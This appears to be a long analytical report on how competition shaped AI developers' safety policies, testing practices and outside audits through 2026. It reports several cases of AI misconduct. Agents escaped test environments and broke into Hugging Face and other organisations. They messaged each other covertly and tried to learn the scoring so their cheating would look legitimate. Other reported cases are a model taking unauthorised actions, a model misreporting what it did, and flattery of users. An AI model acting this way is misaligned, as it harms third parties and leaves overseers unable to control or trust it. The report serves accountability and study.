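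Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approve each risk report and the resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic publishes a redacted report every three to six months. It must bring in an outside reviewer when a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits important information. Anthropic's leaders decide whether a model has passed the threshold, and they or the trust decide whether the omitted information is important.

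Competition also affects what outsiders can learn. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's published findings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR can disagree in public but cannot block anything, whereas even the German banks that underestimated their borrowers' risk needed a supervisor to approve their risk models.

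OpenAI also sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, before reaching a final verdict, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. This is more cautious than waiting for proof, though OpenAI also decides how much doubt justifies a pause.

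### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Eighteen months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

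People often call this pledge unconditional, although Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Critics reply that reserving the right to change a rule is different from having a rule that applies only when rivals comply. They have a point, because in the main text Anthropic specified when it had to pause and made no exception for falling behind.

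Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and had set broad thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but not in its main list of revisions.

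Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic says that its old rules limited the risk from its own models, while the danger to society depends on all developers' models together.

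GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 fits this argument, since it came after the company had loosened the requirements that such a declaration triggers. But a declaration that no longer stops anything is also less useful to the public.

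### The rival clauses compared

OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

Under its safety rules, OpenAI may "adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a "high-risk" system without "comparable" safeguards. A rumour about a rival's plans would not be enough. OpenAI decides what counts as "high-risk" and "comparable", possibly without seeing how the other company's safeguards work. It is free to change nothing, and there is no stated limit on how far it can adjust. But OpenAI set four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase"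 the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI starts with a requirement and may loosen it if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's current clauses impose no general duty to pause unless its rivals are far behind or careful. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

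| Clause | Trigger | Change | Conditions | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements | Confirmed change in the risk landscape; no meaningful rise in overall risk; safeguards stay more protective | Must acknowledge the adjustment publicly |
| Anthropic, 2026: in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | Must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead | None specific to this clause |
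| Anthropic, 2026: careful rivals | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if needed | Its best assessment of what the rivals do | None specific to this clause |
| Anthropic, 2026: a better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it | Need not delay | None specific to this clause |
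| Anthropic, 2026: going ahead because of rivals | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by comparison with rivals | May proceed | Board and trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role | Must report the comparison, how it was used, the benefits of proceeding and its efforts to get regulation |

Anthropic's clauses require it to delay only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. The company admits that it will often know too little to tell whether a clause applies, and in those cases it can go ahead. OpenAI's clause has the opposite default, since OpenAI must confirm certain facts about a rival before it can loosen any of its safety rules.

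Anthropic's duty to wait when it is ahead is also temporary, because waiting reduces its lead. Once the company no longer believes that the lead is significant, it may proceed even if it has not contained the risk. Anthropic does say that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It recommended some safeguards to the industry as a whole, and Google DeepMind left open the possibility that its own adoption of them would depend on what other developers did. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model reached the highest threshold only by "uniquely" enabling a catastrophic attack, so an ability that a rival's model already offered might not count.

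### Why a careful firm might keep going

The defence of these clauses rests on marginal risk, the danger a developer's model adds to the danger that other companies' models already create. If anyone can get the same help with a cyberattack from a competitor, withholding it protects nobody. On this view, a developer should judge a release by the danger it adds rather than by how dangerous the model would be if it were the only one.

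Anthropic also argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In June 2026 it conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange, but said this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

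This second argument depends on the careful firm making its rivals safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains how this might happen in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a safety practice helps attract new recruits to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also admits that it works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and he offers his own experience as evidence. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind did write safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own.

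The main objection to the marginal-risk argument is that other companies can make it too. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk refers to the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. A rival's risk is unavoidable only if the rival would behave the same way whatever Anthropic did. If the rival is loosening its own rules because of Anthropic, each company is treating the other's response to it as unavoidable. The least careful developer can then lower the others' standards without persuading anyone that its own standard is safe.

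A broken promise may also make later agreements harder to reach. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, praises Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the old rule, but he thinks that people relied on the promise and that companies and governments will now find it harder to trust one another. This loss of trust matters even if Anthropic was right about pausing alone, because Anthropic would prefer an agreement between developers, which would require companies to believe each other's promises.

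### Three developers with the same excuse

An example with invented numbers shows when each argument holds. Three companies, Ash, Birch and Cole, have equally capable models, and each chooses its own safeguards. A model has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe in a year with strict safeguards, 4% with moderate ones and 10% with none.

How the risks from different models combine depends on the kind of danger. If a few attackers want help with a weapon and will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, the total risk depends only on that model. But if the danger comes from a model going wrong inside the company that built it, every model adds its own risk.

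| Safeguards at Ash, Birch and Cole | Attackers use the weakest model | Each model adds its own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, strict, none | 10% | 11.8% |
| Moderate, strict, none | 10% | 14.5% |
| Moderate, moderate, none | 10% | 17.1% |
| Moderate, moderate, strict | 4% | 8.8% |
| Strict, strict, strict | 1% | 3.0% |

If attackers can choose among the models, the defence holds for Ash. Once Cole has released a model without safeguards, the risk is 10%, and it stays at 10% when Ash moves from strict to moderate safeguards. Birch can make the same calculation and move too, without adding risk.

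Suppose a court then orders Cole to adopt strict safeguards. If Ash and Birch had stayed strict, the risk would fall to 1%, but because both loosened their safeguards, it falls only to 4%. Neither can lower the risk alone, since attackers would use the other's model. By its own estimate, each company added no risk, but together they made the risk four times what it would have been.

If each model adds its own risk, the marginal-risk argument fails, because Ash's change raises the total risk from 11.8% to 14.5% however reckless Cole is. A developer that uses the argument therefore has to explain which kind of danger it means. The argument is better suited to weapons advice that is already available elsewhere than to a model that might sabotage its own developer's research.

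Under OpenAI's clause, Ash could loosen its safeguards in the first case, but not in the second if it counted 2.7 percentage points as a "meaningful" increase. It would also have to stay more protective than Cole. Cole's safeguards would therefore set a minimum for Ash, which is a little better than setting its standard. But OpenAI's published conditions would not require Ash to return to strict safeguards once Cole improves.

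Under Anthropic's clauses, Ash would have no duty to delay while Cole was careless, because Ash would not be in the lead and its rivals would not all be careful. After Cole improves, if moderate safeguards are too weak to support a strong argument for safety, Ash has to match its rivals only once Birch also improves, and Birch, with the same policy, has to do so only once Ash improves. Both can then be stuck while following their rules, like the firms in the race models that would pace if they expected the other to. Ash would have to try to copy any affordable safeguard of Cole's, but it could keep releasing models while it tried.

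The example also shows that staying in business and lowering safeguards are separate choices. Suppose each model adds its own risk and Ash, which has strict safeguards, leaves the field. The total risk falls only from 11.8% to 10.9%. If Ash had stayed and its research had cut Cole's risk from 10% to 8%, the total would have been 9.8%, so leaving makes things worse. This supports Anthropic's case against stopping alone, if its research helps that much, but it does not justify moderate safeguards at a company that could stay in business with strict ones.

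### Whether a developer has used a rival clause

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly invoked a rival clause to justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge doing so, and the changes it announced in the summer of 2026 made its rules stricter. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had "not yet arisen".

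Anthropic's declaration in November makes its clauses on competitors more relevant. If it expects to build a highly capable model soon, it must consider whether any competitor is close behind. If it had a clear lead, it would have to delay until it could show it had contained the risk. Zinner reports that Anthropic said in the filing it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Later that month, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that the company took the first step "proactively". Anthropic can evidently accept some delay on its own, although Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

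A developer can also respond to competition by rewriting its framework instead of using a rival clause. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic's board can change the company's safety policy after consulting the trust, as long as the company publishes the new version and records the differences. Anthropic removed its strictest rule, the pledge to pause, by revising the policy, and cited what its competitors might do.

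## How AI developers have tested and released under competition

An AI developer can respond to a rival without changing its written rules by testing a model for less time, publishing the results late or leaving some uses unchecked. The evidence that developers have done so varies in quality. Companies have documented some lapses themselves, usually after an embarrassment, and outsiders have established others by comparing dates or reading internal records. Some of the best-known claims come from staff who spoke to journalists anonymously, so nobody else can question them.

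### Testing times in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI announced its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. The newspaper's sources were unnamed employees, one of whom said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

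The evidence that OpenAI rushed its tests is fairly good, because its reply defended their quality but not their schedule. The evidence that competition caused the rush is mostly the release date. OpenAI may well have wanted to upstage Google, but any fixed date would have limited the time for testing. Nobody has shown that longer testing would have changed the decision to release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days for some evaluations, down from months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper cited eight unnamed people familiar with the testing and described OpenAI as under pressure to keep its competitive edge. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and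 had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable up to a point. An automated test that runs overnight can replace weeks of manual work, but not a tester who needs two months to discover a problem nobody thought to test for. METR said on the record that it had about three weeks with early versions of OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, and called this a relatively short time. Three weeks is longer than the "days" the newspaper reported, but far shorter than six months. The fall in testing times is therefore well supported, but the claim that competitors were the reason still depends on the unnamed sources.

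### Late reports and a withdrawn update

In 2023 the leading developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on the capabilities and risks of significant new models. They published several of these reports, known as system cards, weeks after the public began using the models.

| Model | Public release | System card or equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 12 weeks |
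| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at release | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |

Google described the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking promises it made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google denied the accusation.

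Public dates establish these gaps between a model's release and the publication of its test results, so the evidence is solid, but it shows only when the results were published. A company may have finished its tests before release and been slow to write them up. Haste explains that delay well, since a firm in a hurry ships the product first and does the paperwork afterwards. The dates can't show whether a particular rival caused the hurry, because in the spring of 2025 developers were releasing models so often that almost any launch fell within a few weeks of a competitor's.

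On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and within days it withdrew the update because the model had begun flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. In its account the following week, OpenAI wrote that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh their impressions against the favourable results. It later called its decision to launch "the wrong call".

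This looks like an error of judgement. OpenAI had not skipped the tests, and its account mentions neither a deadline nor a competitor. But the error leaned towards commercial interests, because the company trusted a measure of what users liked over its testers' doubts about whether the model was good for users. OpenAI thought the problem arose partly because it had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A firm with no rivals would have less need to please users, but it might still have made the same mistake.

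### Scoring companies against their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades 16 companies on the 2023 commitments, using a detailed scoring sheet and public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on their promise to protect the files that contain their models, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

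A company gets no credit in such a study for anything it does privately, and it may have good reasons not to describe its security. A high score can also make a company look safer than it is. OpenAI came first in a study published the same year its testers complained about lost time. The following year, its agents broke into another company.

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on a wider range of practices. The best overall grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+. The institute is a campaigning organisation, and the grades depend partly on what it thinks companies should do, so a low grade doesn't always mean a company broke a promise. Neither study compares a company's behaviour before and after a rival's launch, so neither can show whether competition lowered the scores.

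### What OpenAI had missed by July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be solving cybersecurity problems without access to the internet or to each other.

OpenAI had made two assessments that turned out to be wrong. It had tested the isolated environment and considered it sound. It had also considered major training runs and internal use of its best models to be the highest-risk work, and had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that those monitors were not running on the evaluations in which the agents escaped. The company calculates that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the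 agents reached Hugging Face.

Staff also had warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. A security team repaired the system and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response did not realize that the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

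Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, about a week after it happened.

Most of this points to error. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some of its safeguards, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which need not have interfered with the test. The tasks were also flawed. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

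There are also signs of haste. The tests resumed within days of the outage, before anyone had connected it to the warnings from May. But the model that did most of the damage was for internal research and had no launch date. OpenAI may still have been less curious about odd behaviour because it was in a general hurry to improve its models. The company's explanation does not mention competitors, though it would have had little reason to bring them up.

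METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, broadly supports OpenAI's description of the agents but differs in emphasis. OpenAI said that a primary driver of the attack was the agents' search for solutions online. The outside investigators concluded that the agents already had the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the examiner.

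The investigators could not determine why OpenAI had missed the warnings. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and excluded its own response from the investigation. Three people spent six days at its offices and relied heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. METR took no payment apart from roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the research. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers had affected some judgement calls in drafting the report. The only evidence on whether rivalry played a part therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

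### Anthropic's evaluations and the British test

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the cases in a review of its test records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, and two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the break-ins, PBS reported.

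The immediate cause was that a test environment run by a third party had been connected to the internet by mistake while the models were running without their usual safeguards. However, the records had been available since April, and Anthropic mentions OpenAI's disclosure in its account of the review. If that disclosure prompted the review, a competitor's accident made Anthropic more careful.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Because the access was deliberate, a misconfigured network cannot explain what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the institute's report of this to 4 August. The institute had no product to sell, so its finding is the hardest of the three to attribute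 to commercial haste in the testing.

Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Here the company directly compared its self-assessment with what later came to light, against its own interest. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including one with a badly configured environment and a task that has no legitimate solution. Anthropic also warned that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find before release, so a longer test of the same kind might also have missed it.

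Developers had received a general warning in May, when METR published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

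When at least three competitors make a similar mistake, one reckless manager is unlikely to be the cause. They may all have underestimated a new kind of behaviour, or they may all have been moving too fast because the others were. Every leading developer has rivals, so there is no company free of competition to compare them with. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, suspected that missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing had contributed to some of the incidents, though he did not say which. Chan also thought that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they use the models internally.

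### Models that only the developer can use

The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for sale, so a rule requiring a system card at release would not have covered it. Because such a rule does not cover unreleased models, it is also hard for outsiders to judge how fast the leading companies are progressing.

Anthropic let METR study internal data over 11 weeks for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Staff using the most capable one estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR calls such reports challenging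 to interpret.

The benchmark scores are better evidence. On Anthropic's own capabilities index, its models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The internal models make it hard to argue that there was only one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the released models alone could have supported that argument. Even well-informed outsiders had guessed too low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

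Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a report of roughly 100 pages. One reason it gave was the risk of helping other developers, which makes this the clearest case from 2024 to 2026 of a company documenting how rivals affected its own conduct. The redactions limited what the public could check, but there is no sign that they changed METR's verdict.

Anthropic's reviewers have had to choose between more access to confidential material and more freedom to publish their evidence. METR's staff saw only the company's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, though the reviewers had little confidential material to reveal. In November, they had far more access but could not publish most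 of their best evidence.

Outside review can still improve a self-assessment. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The report was then revised, and METR reviewed the new version in March, expecting the public text to match it. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another Anthropic risk report, again because the report had been revised. Anthropic had released the model by then, so the corrections improved the argument for a release that had already happened.

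### Pauses and a cancelled release

Developers also held back in 2026, at some cost and with rivals close behind.

| When | Restraint | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| From early April | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and withholds its Mythos model | Concern about Mythos's hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and holds back work on Astra | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's own capabilities |
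| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks and halts outside cyber tests | The three break-ins and the British test |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Another agent evades its internet restrictions |
| Late September | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |

Most of the restraint followed an incident. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's first pause, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for release. OpenAI also moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It reported significant costs and delays but gave no figures. Two weeks was a large part of a release cycle, since OpenAI was ready to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra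 came out.

Anthropic's timing was better. It transferred engineers in early April, according to Gizmodo, months before any of the break-ins became public. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could finish, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's models also made the first of their undetected break-ins in April, which suggests that a company can try hard and still miss what happens in its own tests.

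Anthropic announced its summer pause several weeks after it began. Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause, after OpenAI. A company that slows down secretly gives its rivals no reason to slow down too. The pause was also partial, since Anthropic finished training one of its three internal models in August or September and another in September or October.

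OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a self-assessment can stop a product despite competitive pressure. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its task without asking. thezvi, who quotes the interview, points out that the decision left Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5.5 in a strong position.

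OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision "normal course", because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own actions, so the decision served sales as well as safety and was less of a sacrifice. OpenAI was also facing a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general over the Hugging Face breach and had just paused training for the second time in three months. The case does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

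### Calls to slow down together

In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. President Trump disagreed, as did Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that developers use to train models. Employees of AI developers also argued for restraint in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is evidence of opinion inside the companies but offers little evidence of how any one model was tested.

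When a chief executive asks for a joint slowdown, he implies that his company is going faster than it would if its rivals weren't racing. He should know, but the claim is also convenient for him because it shifts part of the responsibility to other companies. Supporting a proposal that needs everyone's agreement also requires nothing of his company until the others agree.

METR was in the middle of its study when the essay appeared, as ETV Bharat noted. When it reported that Anthropic had sped up, critics called the company's position contradictory. The company may be hypocritical, but a firm that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down and feared slowing down alone would behave the same way. Its behavior could distinguish the two explanations only if it had a clear lead or a binding agreement were available.

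Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that firms already have reason to be careful. The events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped profitable work without an order from a regulator, and OpenAI dropped a model that would have annoyed its customers. But the reasons became strong enough to stop training only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face and three organisations that Anthropic's models entered.

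## How far lessons from other industries apply to AI developers

Most proposals for checking AI developers borrow from an older industry. Opponents of self-assessment point to Boeing, supporters of outside audits point to the auditing of company accounts, and three leading developers are modelling a new standards body on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. By November 2026 companies and governments had begun to act on some of these comparisons, so their weaknesses have practical consequences.

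### Boeing as a warning

Brundage and colleagues, who want independent audits of AI developers, use the 737 MAX to argue against letting companies certify themselves. They write that Boeing self-certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, and conclude that anyone auditing an AI developer must be a "genuinely independent" third party. They also warn that auditors who don't understand a product can end up approving it without real scrutiny.

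"Self-certified" is a loose description of what Boeing did. By the House committee's count, Boeing's staff handled 87% of the certification tasks, but they did so on behalf of the FAA, which could refuse to approve the design. US AI developers need no such approval and write their own standards.

Boeing's judgement on the 737 MAX failed even with a regulator involved, so critics can reasonably argue that an AI developer's judgement deserves even less trust. But the case does not show that requiring outside approval would solve the problem, because the FAA approved MCAS without being told about Boeing's ten-second test. The more useful lesson for AI is about disclosure, since an outside check does little good if the people doing it are not told what the company's own staff have found.

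Brundage and colleagues also describe a form of self-assessment that they think works. In the European Union, makers of many products declare their own products safe, but they must test them against a common standard, keep detailed records and accept legal responsibility. High-risk products also need a review by an accredited outside body. Retailers and insurers ask for the paperwork, and authorities spot-check goods on sale. AI developers could already keep such records, but they have no common standard to test against.

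### Company accounts and AI audits

Brundage and colleagues use financial auditing as a working model of outside checks. Accountants read a company's confidential books and publish a conclusion that investors can use. In the AI version, the system card takes the place of the financial statement, and an auditor checks whether the card is credible and whether the company's safeguards work.

Brundage and colleagues grade such audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. A Level 2 auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. A Level 4 auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.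 Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon.

The lower levels of audit might miss emissions cheating like Volkswagen's. An auditor who relied on the company's own laboratory results would have passed its diesels.

Financial audits have a poor record of catching fraud too, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it, and missed a fraud that destroyed both firms. The United States now has a public board that inspects auditors, and it has repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

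The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on what an auditor can verify. An accountant can confirm a company's cash by writing to its bank, but nobody outside an AI developer holds a separate record of how dangerous its model is. The safety auditor has to measure the danger, using methods that experts still dispute. Most of a company's accounts also describe a year that has ended, while a safety auditor has to predict what a model will do. Accountants have a milder form of this problem when they judge whether a bank's borrowers will repay.

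Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer: payment by insurers, by business customers in high-stakes industries, from a fund run by a regulator, or through an industry-wide levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but recommend no model because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat experiment supports a central fund, though only as one part of a package. Insurers have a strong reason to measure risk accurately if they will have to pay for accidents. But with few accidents to learn from, they may prefer to exclude AI from their policies, and some have already asked governments for decisions on exclusions.

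Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a bigger market for audits. They acknowledge that assessors need a developer's goodwill to see its next model and may soften their findings to keep that goodwill. Banning developers from paying assessors would not remove this pressure.

### A stockbrokers' regulator for AI

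OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight by early 2027 at the latest. The founders are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms.

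Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the authority's planned work includes setting qualifications for independent auditors, setting rules for reporting accidents, and defining how companies' voluntary safety promises should work in practice. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, alongside the small government centre that already does so.

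FINRA gets much of its strength from the law. A US broker that deals with the public generally has to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders of the new authority have not set out any enforcement powers. An AI developer could apparently leave it and carry on as before. As planned, the authority looks more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme without sanctions, than like FINRA.

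The three companies originally intended to work with the government. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House told the companies to reach agreement within the industry first, and some of their representatives still hope for a link with the government later. Such a link would make the comparison with FINRA much stronger.

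The choice of members also matters. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan, reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. The authority would write the tests that determine which models need assessing. Some people in the industry fear that it will keep out smaller competitors, particularly open-source developers, who may have little say in the standards. A standard that only three rich companies can afford to meet would protect them from competition, whether or not it improved safety.

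### Which kinds of cooperation the law allows

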